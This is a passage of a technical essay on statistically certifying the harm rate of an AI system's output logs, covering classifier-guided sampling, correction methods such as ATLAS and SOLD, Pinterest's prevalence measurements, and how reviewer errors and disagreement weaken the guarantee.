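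## Using an AI classifier to choose and correct the reviews

An AI classifier can read every output in a log, including the hundreds of thousands that no person will review. Suppose it gives each output i a score s_i between 0 and 1 that predicts the harm label h_i. The scores alone can't certify the harm rate, because nobody knows beforehand how accurate they are on this log, but they can shorten an audit in two ways. The auditor can draw outputs with high scores more often, so that reviewers see more of the harmful ones. The auditor can also use the scores to predict the harm rate of the whole log, and use the reviews to measure how far off the prediction is. In this section, an expert labels every output drawn, and we take these labels as correct.

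### Correcting a prediction

The harm rate splits exactly into two parts:

θ = Σ w_i s_i + Σ w_i (h_i − s_i).

The first sum is the rate the classifier predicts, which the auditor can calculate before any review. The second is the total error of that prediction. Missed harm makes it larger and false alarms make it smaller. Only the second sum needs reviews. If the auditor draws output i with probability q(i), the quantity

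Z = Σ w_j s_j + (h_i − s_i) × w_i / q(i)

equals θ on average, whatever the scores are, as long as every output has some chance of being drawn. (In the weighted test, Z_t estimated only the unread harm, but this Z estimates the whole rate.) Poor scores make Z noisier without biasing it, so a bet on Z stays fair. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference when the predictions come from a machine-learning model.

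Election audits use the same idea. Ek, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More With Less*, describe comparison audits, in which officials draw a ballot at random, read it, and compare it with the voting machine's own record of that ballot. The machine must commit to its records before the audit starts. With ballots scored as before, from 0 for Bob to 1 for Alice, and m as Alice's reported lead as a share of all ballots, each draw gives

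(1 + true score − recorded score) / (2 − m).

Alice won exactly when the average of this quantity over all ballots exceeds one half. A ballot that matches its record gives 1/(2 − m), slightly more than one half, so every match is evidence that Alice won. With a lead of 1% and a 5% risk limit, about 600 matching ballots are enough. BRAVO, which ignores the machine's records, would need about 60,000 ballots for the same contest, according to the formula quoted earlier.

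An ordinary log audit already has a hundredfold saving like this, so a classifier can't add one. Ek and colleagues also study a simpler version that only counts mismatches between ballots and records. Auditing a log is the same as this version, with a record that labels every output harmless. When fewer than one output in a thousand is harmful, that record is already more than 99.9% accurate, so a classifier can improve only on the few outputs the record gets wrong.

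Perfect scores show how much improvement is possible. If every score equals its harm label, every Z equals θ, and at the largest stake each review multiplies the wealth by about 1 + (θ0 − θ). The audit then takes about ln(1/α)/(θ0 − θ) reviews. For OpenAI's harassment rate of 0.056% and a tolerance of 0.1%, it takes about 6,800 reviews instead of 25,800. The auditor still has to do these reviews, because a classifier that missed hundreds of harmful outputs could have produced the same scores. If the log is clean, the audit takes about 3,000 reviews even without a classifier, and perfect scores don't reduce that number.

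Real classifiers raise many false alarms when harm is rare, which limits the saving. Suppose a log of a million outputs contains 500 harmful ones, and a classifier flags 5,000 outputs, including 450 of the harmful ones. The auditor gives each flagged output a score of 9% and every other output a score near zero. With equal-chance draws, the correction reduces the variance of Z by roughly the share of harmful outputs that are flagged multiplied by the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Here that is 90% × 9%, or about 8%. If the classifier had flagged only 900 outputs, including the same 450 harmful ones, the reduction would have been 45%.

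Shekhar and colleagues let the reviews decide how far to trust the scores. They add to each observation the term

β × (score of the drawn output − average score under the draw),

which is zero on average and so leaves the bet fair. This is a control variate, a standard device for reducing noise in simulations. At the start of an audit with equal weights and equal chances, β = −1 gives the full correction above, and β = 0 ignores the classifier. The auditor estimates β from earlier reviews. In the simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, closer correlation between the scores and the truth brought larger savings. But when harm is rare, the reviews contain no correlation to learn from until the reviewer has found some harm, so β stays near zero for the first few thousand reviews of a good log.

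### Steering the draw towards high scores

The most direct way to use the classifier's scores to choose reviews is to draw each output with probability proportional to w_i × s_i. In the weighted test, Z_t is then S × h_i/s_i, where S is the weighted total of the unread scores. If the scores are perfect, Z_t has no variance. Shekhar and colleagues prove that drawing in proportion to the true misstatement is ideal in this sense, and they recommend the score-based version when the scores are known to be accurate.

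Their condition is that the ratio s_i/h_i lies between 1 − a′ and 1 + a′ for every transaction, with a′ known in advance. For a′ = 0.1, the accuracy they simulate, their bound on the growth of wealth is at least 83% of its ideal value. The condition can hold in accounts where every entry is misstated to some degree, as in their simulations. It has no realistic chance of holding for labels of 0 or 1, because with a′ = 0.1 a classifier would have to score every harmless output exactly 0 and every harmful one at least 0.9, which would identify all the harmful outputs without an audit.

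A certificate needs only a weaker condition, that no harmful output scores below some known floor. False alarms then do not invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the average score is 0.002 and every harmful output scores at least 0.5. At most 4,000 outputs in a million can score that high. If the log's harmful rate were at the 0.1% tolerance, at least one in four of those outputs would be harmful, so eleven clean reviews would certify the log.

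A clean audit takes much longer if a harmful output can have a score near zero. An output with a score of 0.0001 is 20 times less likely to be drawn than in an equal-chance draw, and if it is drawn and is harmful, Z_t jumps to about 20. The bettor has to be able to survive that jump, so the stake can be at most about 1/20, and a clean audit takes about 60,000 reviews instead of 3,000, even if the log contains no such output. In general, the length of a clean audit grows by a factor of the average score divided by the lowest score that a harmful output could have. Unless all scores are equal, some outputs score below average, and without an assumption about the classifier, any of them could be harmful, so this kind of steering makes the audit of a clean log longer.

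A score of exactly zero is worse, because the draw can never select an output with that score. If 600 of a log's 1,500 harmful outputs score zero, the audit would treat the harm rate as 0.09% and could certify a log that is 50% over the tolerance.

The usual safeguard is to mix in uniform draws, making a share ε of the draws in proportion to weight alone. Each output's chance of being drawn is then at least ε times its ordinary chance, so Z_t can't exceed 1/ε. A clean audit takes up to about 10,000 reviews if ε is 30%, and up to about 6,000 if ε is 50%. The extra reviews are of high-scoring outputs, which provide no evidence about harm among the low-scoring ones.

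An auditor can also steer reviews less strongly toward one group of outputs. The next table covers the earlier log, where the classifier flags 5,000 outputs and catches 450 of the 500 harmful ones, and a log where it flags 5,000 outputs and none is harmful. The tolerance is 0.1%, the risk limit is 5%, and the bettor makes the best constant stake in each case.

| How the auditor uses the flags | Average reviews, 500 harmful outputs | Reviews, no harmful outputs |
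|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 19,500 | 3,000 |
| Equal-chance draws, corrected prediction | 17,600 | 3,050 |
| All flagged outputs first, then random draws from the rest | 12,800 | 8,000 |
| 17% of draws from the flagged outputs, the rest from the others | 9,500 | 3,600 |

The 17% split minimises the variance of Z for the log with 500 harmful outputs. It halves the number of reviews for that log but increases the number for the clean log by a fifth. Reading all the flagged outputs first is less efficient but the easiest to explain. It also finds all 450 harmful outputs that the classifier flagged, which the provider may want to act on anyway.

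### ATLAS and its four datasets

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, published in October 2026, Lin, Krever and colleagues combine steering with correction. They built their method for biodiversity credits, which pay landowners partly according to the wildlife that camera traps record, so wrong labels can be expensive. In the Kenyan records they studied, the diversity calculated from the submitted labels was 8.16 effective species, but it fell to 4.94 after experts corrected the labels.

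The method, called ATLAS, divides the records into groups, or strata, such as all the records labelled as zebras. (An auditor of an AI log could group outputs by score or by topic.) For each group g, it predicts an error rate p_g, starting at 50% and learning from each expert review. It then picks a group at random with probability Q_g, and an expert checks one unread record from that group, each being equally likely. If the group has n_g unread records, the observation is

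Z = predicted overall rate + (label − p_g) × n_g / (N × Q_g),

where the label is 1 if the submitted species was wrong. The predicted rate counts reviewed records at their true labels and unread ones at their group's prediction. This is the residual formula again, and its average is the true rate however bad the predictions are. ATLAS then bets on Z in both directions to build a confidence sequence.

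The allocation rule is

Q_g = 0.3 × n_g / Σ n_k + 0.7 × n_g σ_g / Σ n_k σ_k, with σ_g = √(p_g(1 − p_g)).

The first term is the uniform safeguard. The second, called Neyman allocation, gives more reviews to groups that are large and uncertain, and it would minimise the variance of Z if the predictions were exact. If 10,000 unread zebra records have a predicted error rate of 1% and 1,000 unread lion records have one of 30%, the lions would get about 25% of the reviews, although they are only 9% of the records.

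Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on four datasets for which experts had already corrected every label: the 33,403 Kenyan records, 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10N), 30,908 larger ones (ReImageNet) and 301,353 words from news articles (CleanCoNLL). They replayed each audit along 100 random paths and counted the reviews needed to narrow the 95.5% confidence interval for the error rate to ±2 percentage points. The table gives the median counts.

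| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS with uniform draws | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Financial audit, score-proportional draws | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| Financial audit, uniform draws and control variate | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Prior-posterior ratio | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |

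The control-variate audit had the lowest median on CleanCoNLL but reached the target on only 75 of the 100 paths, while ATLAS reached it on all 100. The CIFAR-10N counts exclude the two extra human labels per photograph that ATLAS used to form its groups.

Most of the saving on the Kenyan data came from correction. When Lin and colleagues replaced the predictions with a constant, ATLAS needed about 2,450 reviews. Learned predictions with uniform draws reduced this to 814, and steering reduced it to 603. Steering matters more when some errors count more than others. For the Kenyan diversity score, it cut the median from 2,550 reviews to 1,625.

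Bad predictions can make steering take more reviews than uniform draws. When Lin and colleagues made the predictions strongly overconfident, steering took 1,260 reviews and uniform draws took 883. When they reversed the ranking of the groups by uncertainty, so that reviewers went mostly to the wrong groups, steering took 4,441 reviews and uniform draws took 1,775, and 35 of the 100 steered audits had not reached the target after 5,000 reviews.

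Lin and colleagues also checked how often the intervals contained the true rate at every one of 5,000 reviews. The control-variate audit's intervals did so on 90 of the 100 Kenyan paths, and on 97 or 98 paths for each of the other datasets. A valid method at 95.5% confidence would succeed on 90 or fewer paths only about 1.5% of the time. The paper reports the shortfall without explaining it. It may be chance, since the paper contains dozens of such counts and ATLAS fell to 91 with the constant prediction. A faulty stake could also be the cause, because the stake limit that Shekhar and colleagues print doesn't allow for the control-variate term, and a stake above the true limit can put the bettor in debt.

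A separate version of ATLAS replaces the bets with a statistical model of label errors. It measured the diversity score after a median of only 250 reviews, and its interval contained the true value when it stopped on 96 of 100 paths. But the interval contained the true value at every check up to that point on only 71 paths, so its intervals don't give the protection against repeated checks that a certificate needs.

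The main limitation for harmful outputs is the target of ±2 percentage points, which is 20 times a tolerance of 0.1%. In a log with very little harm, an auditor could reach that precision without a classifier, after about 93 reviews that find no harm. The datasets also had far more errors than a typical log has harmful outputs: 1.2% of labels in CleanCoNLL, 8.1% in ReImageNet and, judging by the variance that Lin and colleagues report, about 18% in Kenya. Steering reduced the number of reviews by 26% in Kenya but only 4% in CleanCoNLL, where errors were rarest.

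### When the AI judge is nearly certain

A more accurate classifier can make a steered audit slower. Zhou, Xie and Liu found this in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), which studies how a developer can tell whether an update has made a model more accurate. Each prompt is scored 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. An AI judge predicts the score for every prompt, and people label a selected few.

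Suppose the judge assigns a 99% probability to only the new version being right, so its prediction is close to 1. Neyman allocation rarely sends this prompt to a person, because the judge's prediction leaves little uncertainty. But the true result could still be −1, nearly 2 below the prediction, and the correction would divide that difference by the very small probability of sending the prompt to a person. The bettor must therefore keep every stake small to guard against such a large correction. In the hardest simulated case, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels with a judge that was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 with one that was 99.9% accurate.

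Zhou and colleagues' method, SOLD, gives every prompt a chance of being selected at least proportional to how far its result could fall below the prediction. In a log audit, the danger is instead that an output is more harmful than predicted, by up to 1 − s_i for an output with score s_i. When harm is rare, 1 − s_i is close to 1 for nearly every output, so SOLD's rule would give nearly all outputs a similar minimum chance, and the result would be close to a uniform draw.

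In their tests too, most of the savings in labels came from correction. Averaged over 40 simulated settings, uniform draws with a corrected prediction needed 1.16 times as many labels as SOLD, while Neyman allocation needed 6.49 times as many. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the ratios were 1.36 and 9.47, and uniform draws without the judge needed 5.41 times as many labels as SOLD. Zhou and colleagues also cite a result that correction saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

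*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a stream of new cases instead of a closed list. As each case arrives, one or more AI judges score it, and a random draw determines whether a person labels it too. The chance of human labeling is higher when the human label is hard to predict, and it never falls below a fixed minimum. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

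The random decision matters because reviewers might otherwise see only the cases the judge flags. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that averaging the labels of such cases can give the wrong answer however many reviews are done. They give more weight to labels that were less likely to be collected, and use the corrected averages to find the best of several customer-service systems. In a test on classifying support tickets, the method chose the right system in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by 90%.

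These methods guarantee different things:

| Method | What the result describes | Error guarantee | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A closed list, drawn without replacement | Finite-sample and anytime-valid | Shown in experiments |
| Zhou and colleagues | A closed list, drawn with replacement | Finite-sample and anytime-valid | Optimal only as the risk limit approaches zero |
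| Gao and colleagues | The source of an independent stream | Finite-sample and anytime-valid | Optimal only in the long run |
| Ao and colleagues | The best of several systems on a stream | Anytime-valid | Near-optimal bounds on total cost |

An auditor could apply the method of Gao and colleagues to a closed log by drawing outputs with replacement, so that the draws are independent and each is harmful with probability θ. If the auditor applied the method directly to live traffic, the interval would instead estimate the harm rate of the process that produces the outputs, and it would be valid only if that process never changed.

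### Pinterest's daily measurements

The closest practice in regular use is at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run there daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy, which is a harm rate weighted by views.

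Each day, the system samples content with probability roughly proportional to

views × (risk score + ε).

The small constant ε guards against scores near zero, and content that has no score yet gets the day's median. A language model then labels the sample, following a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so a change in the risk model affects the estimate's precision but does not bias it. Dobi and colleagues report that AI labelling made the process about 15 times faster and more than ten times cheaper than human review. The same sample can also be used for separate estimates by country, part of the site and age of the content.

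Pinterest built the system to follow trends, and it lacks the guarantees of a certificate. Its 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, an approximation meant for a single look at a large sample. Even if each daily interval had exactly a 95% chance of containing the true value, about 18 of a year's 365 intervals would miss it. The approximation is also unreliable when violations are very rare. If the sample contains no violations, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though a sample of 3,000 with no violations is compatible with a harm rate of nearly 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise teams to choose settings that bring enough violations into the sample.

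The headline figure is normally the rate of the AI's verdicts, with no correction for its mistakes. Pinterest compares the labels with human judgments and switches on a correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the AI's bias is large enough to look like a real trend. (How to correct for reviewer error is the subject of a later section.)

### What it takes to bound a classifier's misses

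A classifier saves the most reviews when the harm rate is close to the tolerance and most of the flagged outputs are harmful. At a harm rate of 0.08% and a tolerance of 0.1%, an audit needs an average of 139,000 reviews without a classifier and about 15,000 with perfect scores. Scoring the outputs adds a cost, however, which in an example by Ao and colleagues is one cent per output, compared with 20 cents for a human review. At those prices, scoring a million outputs would cost $10,000, as much as 50,000 human reviews. The same money would buy only about 600 reviews from an expert who charges $100 an hour and takes ten minutes per review.

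On a clean log, no way of choosing reviews can beat plain random sampling without an assumption about where harm can be. A classifier can supply that assumption if someone can put an upper bound on the number of harmful outputs it misses. In the earlier example, with a tolerance of ten in a million, 2,588 clean reviews are enough if all the harm must be among 10,000 flagged outputs. To check that assumption by sampling, the auditor would have to show that the other 990,000 outputs contain fewer than ten harmful ones. This takes about 256,000 clean reviews, nearly as many as a plain random audit of the whole log.

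Using evidence from earlier logs requires fewer new reviews. Suppose experts have collected a random sample of 300 harmful outputs from past traffic, without using the classifier to find them, and the classifier flags all 300. The auditor can then be 95% confident that it flags at least 99% of the harmful outputs in that traffic. If the same were true of the new log, the auditor could read its 5,000 flagged outputs, find 450 harmful ones, and conclude that the total was unlikely to be much above 455. But users may since have discovered a new way to provoke harmful outputs. If the new log contained another 600 of these, all with classifier scores near zero, the auditor would still find only 450 and would certify a log with 1,050 harmful outputs.

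## What the guarantee means when reviewers make mistakes

The auditor never observes a harm label directly. What enters the calculation is a verdict v_i, the reviewer's answer for output i. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove their guarantee for a list of N fixed numbers, and the proof doesn't depend on what the numbers stand for. If each output would receive one fixed verdict whenever a reviewer read it, the confidence sequence covers the verdict rate

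θ_v = Σ w_i v_i

exactly as it covered θ when we assumed perfect labels. The chance of certifying a log whose verdict rate is at or above the tolerance is at most α. By itself, this implies nothing about the harm rate. A reviewer who never flags anything would certify a log in which every output is harmful, and the mathematics would still be correct.

Lin and colleagues prove that their intervals are valid "for every labeling". They treat the experts' labels as the truth but acknowledge that experts can be wrong and advise future users to allow for it.

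### Verdicts that vary

A reviewer may flag a borderline output one day and pass it the next, so an output may not have one fixed verdict. Suppose that someone randomly drew a verdict for every output before the audit, using the reviewer's probability of flagging that output, and revealed it only when the auditor selected the output. The results would be statistically the same as those of a live review. Because the verdicts were fixed before the audit, the guarantee applies to their average.

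That average depends partly on chance. If a log of a million outputs has 2,000 harmful ones, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each one and raises no false alarms, the envelopes will usually contain between about 955 and 1,045 flags. The verdict rate could therefore fall on either side of a 0.1% tolerance.

The envelopes also work for a team of reviewers with different standards, provided that each output is assigned to a reviewer at random. Those standards can differ a lot. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled the same 1,050 chatbot responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. A certificate should name the review process as well as the log, because a different team could produce a different θ_v.

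What reviewers see on the screen may affect their labels. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed 120 AI-generated video ads with an AI judge's findings in front of them. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product, although the judge's precision was only 46% measured against labels from people who hadn't seen its output. If reviewers in a log audit can see the classifier's score, a low score might lead them to pass a harmful output.

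### When the order matters

The envelopes fail if a verdict depends on when the reviewer reads the output or on what the audit has found so far. The same output could then get different verdicts under different audit histories, so there would be no fixed θ_v for the confidence sequence to cover.

Fatigue is the simplest case. Suppose a log is exactly at the 0.1% tolerance, and the reviewer catches all the harm in the first 1,000 reviews but only half of it after that. The chance of 2,990 clean verdicts in a row is then about 14%, instead of the intended 5%. Learning causes a similar problem if a reviewer recognises a new kind of harm only after passing several examples of it. An AI judge's accuracy can also change if its supplier updates the model partway through an audit. Dobi and colleagues keep to one model version where they can.

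A reviewer who knows the running result can do more damage. With the constant stake of 0.8, one more finding delays the certificate by about 2,000 reviews. Suppose the reviewer can see the wealth and stops flagging harmful outputs once it reaches $10. Every later verdict is clean, so the wealth is sure to reach $20. In a log at the tolerance, the chance of a false certificate is then the chance of reaching $10, which is about 10%. If the reviewer stops flagging at $5, it is about 20%. The auditor should therefore hide both the wealth and the tally of findings from the people who read the outputs.

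Reviewers' error rates also depend on how common harm is in what they read. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When one image in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. A second experiment, on a medical labelling app, kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20% and varied only their share in the images with known answers, on which people got feedback. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more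 false alarms.

In a log with one harmful output in a thousand, harm is a hundred times rarer than in the first experiment. Recall could be even lower, though students who classify cells for course credit may not perform like trained policy reviewers. A plain random order keeps the frequency of harm steady, but reading all of a classifier's flagged outputs first, as in one of the earlier designs, makes it drop sharply once reviewers reach the unflagged outputs. In that example, one in 11 flagged outputs was harmful, compared with about one in 20,000 of the rest. Reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the harmful outputs in the unflagged group.

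### From verdicts to harm

For labels and verdicts of 0 or 1, the verdict rate splits into flags on harmful outputs and flags on harmless ones:

θ_v = Σ w_i h_i v_i + Σ w_i (1 − h_i) v_i.

The recall r is the share of the harmful weight that reviewers flag, so the first sum is rθ. The false-alarm rate a is the share of the harmless weight that they flag, so the second sum is a(1 − θ). Therefore

θ_v = rθ + a(1 − θ).

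This equation is exact even if reviewers are better at some topics than others, as long as r and a are the weighted rates in this log. Dobi and colleagues give the same weighted equation and warn that a test set chosen for convenience can produce the wrong rates if errors are more common on widely seen content. Suppose a log has ten harmful replies, nine with 10 views each and one with 910. A reviewer who misses only the reply with 910 views has a recall of 90% by replies but 9% by views.

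Now suppose the audit gives an upper limit U on θ_v. The auditor may know nothing about the false-alarm rate, but it can't be negative, so rθ ≤ θ_v ≤ U and

θ ≤ U/r.

If U is 0.1% and recall is at least 80%, the harm rate is at most 0.125%, or 1,250 outputs in a million. The table shows this maximum for other levels of recall, and the number of clean verdicts needed to certify a harm rate below 0.1% if that recall were known.

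| Recall at least | Highest harm rate if U = 0.1% | Clean verdicts needed to certify 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 2,990 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 3,740 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 5,970 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 14,870 |

The same bound works for severity labels if r is the share of the total severity that the verdicts capture, with no credit where a verdict is too high. If the auditor has no minimum for recall, there is no limit on the harm rate at all. (The next section covers how to estimate r and a.)

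### Misses and false alarms do different damage

When reviewers miss harmful outputs, the audit can certify a log that contains more harm than the tolerance allows. If 2,000 outputs in a million are harmful, recall is 40%, and there are no false alarms, the verdict rate is 0.08%. The true rate is 0.2%, twice the 0.1% tolerance, but more reviews make a false certificate more likely, and an audit that continues long enough will certify the log. The 5% risk limit does not prevent this, because it applies to the verdict rate, which is below the tolerance.

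Election auditors can compensate for some mistakes by tightening the risk limit. Sridhar and Rivest (2018), in *k-Cut*, study a quick way to pick ballots, in which officials cut the stack several times, like a deck of cards, and take the top ballot. This makes some ballots slightly more likely to be picked than others. Sridhar and Rivest work out how much this bias could raise the chance of accepting a wrong outcome and subtract that amount from the risk limit. For 1,000 draws with six cuts each, the adjustment is less than one percentage point. They say their framework can also handle counting mistakes.

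The adjustment works when mistakes change the chance of acceptance by a small, known amount. If reviewers keep missing harmful outputs in an open-ended audit, that chance can rise from 5% to nearly 100%. In the example with 40% recall, even a risk limit of one in a million would only delay the false certificate.

False alarms mainly stop a good log from passing. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.01% and reviewers wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless outputs. Even if they catch every harmful output, they will flag about 0.51% of all outputs, and roughly 50 of every 51 flags will be wrong. A larger sample will not bring this rate under the 0.1% limit for a certificate. To have any chance of a certificate, the provider would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.09%, or one mistake in 1,100 harmless outputs. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in detecting users in distress, noting that if a disease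 affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

For this reason, Dobi and colleagues, who track trends at Pinterest, worry mostly about false alarms. They calculate that if the harm rate is 0.1%, recall is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be 90% too high. They therefore tune their AI labeller to raise as few false alarms as possible while keeping recall above a minimum. For a certificate, high recall matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a false alarm can only make a wrong certificate less likely.

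Missed harms and false alarms can cancel out, but an auditor who doesn't know both error rates can't count on it. A verdict rate of 0.09% could come from a log with a harm rate of 0.01% and a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, or from a log with a harm rate of 0.18% whose reviewers missed half of the harmful outputs.

### Reading everything doesn't help

The bounds that held with certainty in the weighted test are certain only for θ_v. In the log of eight replies, reply A had 40 of the 100 views and the tolerance was 30%. Suppose A was fully harmful and the reviewer missed it. The true harm rate is then 47%. After the reviewer reads A, C and B, the "certain" upper bound is 32%, still above the tolerance. One more harmless reply lowers it to 27% or less and certifies the log.

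A false alarm can make the lower bound wrong in the same way. If A is actually harmless, the true rate is 7%. But if the reviewer gives reply C a severity of 1 instead of 0.2, the lower bound rises to 10%, which is above the true rate.

Reading the entire log removes the sampling error but not the reviewers' errors. In the example with 40% recall, the interval shrinks to a single value, 0.08%, which equals θ_v, but θ is 2.5 times as large.

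People also make mistakes when they count every ballot by hand. Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* describes a 2012 experiment in which teams simulated two common counting methods. The error rate was 0.5% to 1% when one person read each vote aloud, a second checked it against the ballot, and two others kept the tally. It was up to 2% when three people sorted the ballots for one contest at a time and each kept a separate tally sheet.

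A 2% error is harmless in an election that the winner carried by 20 points, but it would swamp a tolerance of 0.1%.

### Appeals and second readers

The effect of a second reading depends on which outputs get one. Suppose the first reviewer catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. An appeal panel then rereads only the flagged outputs and upholds 80% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones. Overall recall falls to 72%, and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%.

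A log with a true harm rate of 0.01%, which had no chance of passing before, now has a verdict rate of about 0.017% and passes easily. But a log with 1,200 harmful outputs in a million, a true harm rate of 0.12%, can also pass. The first reviewer would flag about 6,070 of its outputs, 1,080 of them correctly. The panel would uphold 864 of the correct flags and about 100 of the wrong ones, for a verdict rate of 0.096%.

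An appeal like this cannot catch a harmful output that the first reviewer passed, so it can lower recall but not raise it. The auditor must use the final recall of 72% in the U/r bound. When U is 0.1%, this raises the limit on the rate of harmful outputs from 0.111% to 0.139%. The provider must also appeal every flag, or choose which to appeal by a rule fixed in advance. If it appeals only when the audit is going badly, the verdicts depend on the running result again.

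Having several people review every output can reduce both kinds of error. On Pinterest's test sets for two policies, a majority vote of three trained reviewers had a recall about 3 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's, and a false-alarm rate 1 to 2 points lower. But a majority vote catches fewer harmful outputs than a single reviewer when most reviewers miss the harm. If three independent reviewers each catch 40% of harmful outputs, a majority of them catches only 35%. In the experiment by Epping and colleagues where one image in ten was cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than the average student did.

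The auditor could instead count an output as harmful if any reader flags it. In the example with three readers, this raises recall to 78%, but it also causes more false alarms. The gain will be smaller if the readers often miss the same outputs, which is likely when they all see very few harmful outputs.

### Mistakes and disagreements

So far, we have assumed that h_i has a correct value, which a reviewer can get wrong. But two careful people sometimes disagree about the same output under the same policy, and the policy may not determine a correct label.

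High overall agreement can hide a lot of disagreement about which responses are harmful when harm is rare. The two annotators in the study by Mishra and colleagues agreed on 92.6% of the responses, mostly because both passed the same harmless ones. At least one of them flagged 171 responses, but both flagged only 93 of those. Their kappa was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

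Reviewers agree less on harder cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for people judging borderline prompts, chosen because a strong AI filter got them wrong. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply in a sensitive mental health conversation was desirable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that AI annotators also disagree, with any two of the models it tested giving conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in a public safety dataset. None of these figures applies directly to ordinary traffic, where most outputs are plainly harmless.

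Some disagreements don't affect an audit. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), people disagreed most often about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, and both would get a label of 0.

Someone has to look at the disputed cases to tell a reviewer's mistake from a gap in the policy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave annotators a policy with over 300 lines on harassment alone. The annotators judged whether users in 392 test conversations were trying to cause or obtain harm. Three annotators disagreed on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment and 30.1% for non-violent crime. For three AI models given the same policy, the figures were 1.4%, 3.8% and 8.4%.

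Berlin and Swanda then examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. Some annotators had filed a conversation under a related category instead of judging the one in question. Others had reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the policy's tests. These were mistakes, because the policy did give an answer. (Agreement among the AI models doesn't prove them right, however, since they may share the same blind spots.)

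In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) looked for gaps in the rules at Reddit. They had an AI model judge whether the written rules could justify each of more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model. In a random sample of 26,902 decisions, the moderation model scored only 45.7% on F1, a measure of how well it matched the human moderators' decisions, but the rules could justify 92.3% of its decisions. In a sample with more contested cases, its F1 score was 54.3%, and the rules could justify 87.3% of its decisions. When the moderation model approved a post that human moderators had removed, the rules could justify the approval about 80% of the time.

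The gaps of 46.6 and 33 points overstate the problem, because F1 excludes posts that both the model and the moderators approved, while the other measure includes them. A justifiable approval may still be wrong, since the same rules may also justify removal. The human check on the AI auditor covered only 30 cases, though 121 people took part and their ratings correlated fairly well with the auditor's scores (0.66).

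A second experiment at Reddit is more useful for writing a policy. For 37,286 decisions in one community, the AI auditor also judged whether the rules could support the opposite decision. The rules could support it in 18.2% of cases when the auditor was given only their headings, in 8.8% when it was also given short descriptions, and in 7.4% when it was given the full text with exceptions and examples. Berlin and Swanda found a similar effect in real ChatGPT conversations. With a one-paragraph definition, pairs of AI models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full policy, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 in 1,000, which could still be more than a tolerance of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

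If the policy doesn't settle whether some outputs are harmful, θ is a range instead of a single number. Suppose 0.03% of outputs clearly break the policy and careful readers would disagree about another 0.2%. The harm rate is 0.03% if the disputed outputs count as harmless and 0.23% if they count as harmful, so even reviewers who make no mistakes can't determine whether it is below 0.1%.

The cautious choice is to count disputed outputs as harmful. Sridhar and Rivest mention a similar rule for elections, which counts a ballot that officials can't find as a vote for the runner-up. The provider could then certify only a tolerance above 0.23%. To certify a lower tolerance, it would have to use disputed outputs from an older log to add the missing rulings to its policy before the audit.

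## Bounding true harm with fallible reviewers

The bound θ ≤ U/r requires a lower bound on the reviewer's recall. This can't be estimated from one reviewer's verdicts alone, because the records don't distinguish harmful outputs that the reviewer passed from harmless ones. It requires other evidence, such as outputs already known to be harmful, error rates measured on other data, expert checks, or patterns of agreement and disagreement among several reviewers.

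### Dividing the risk limit

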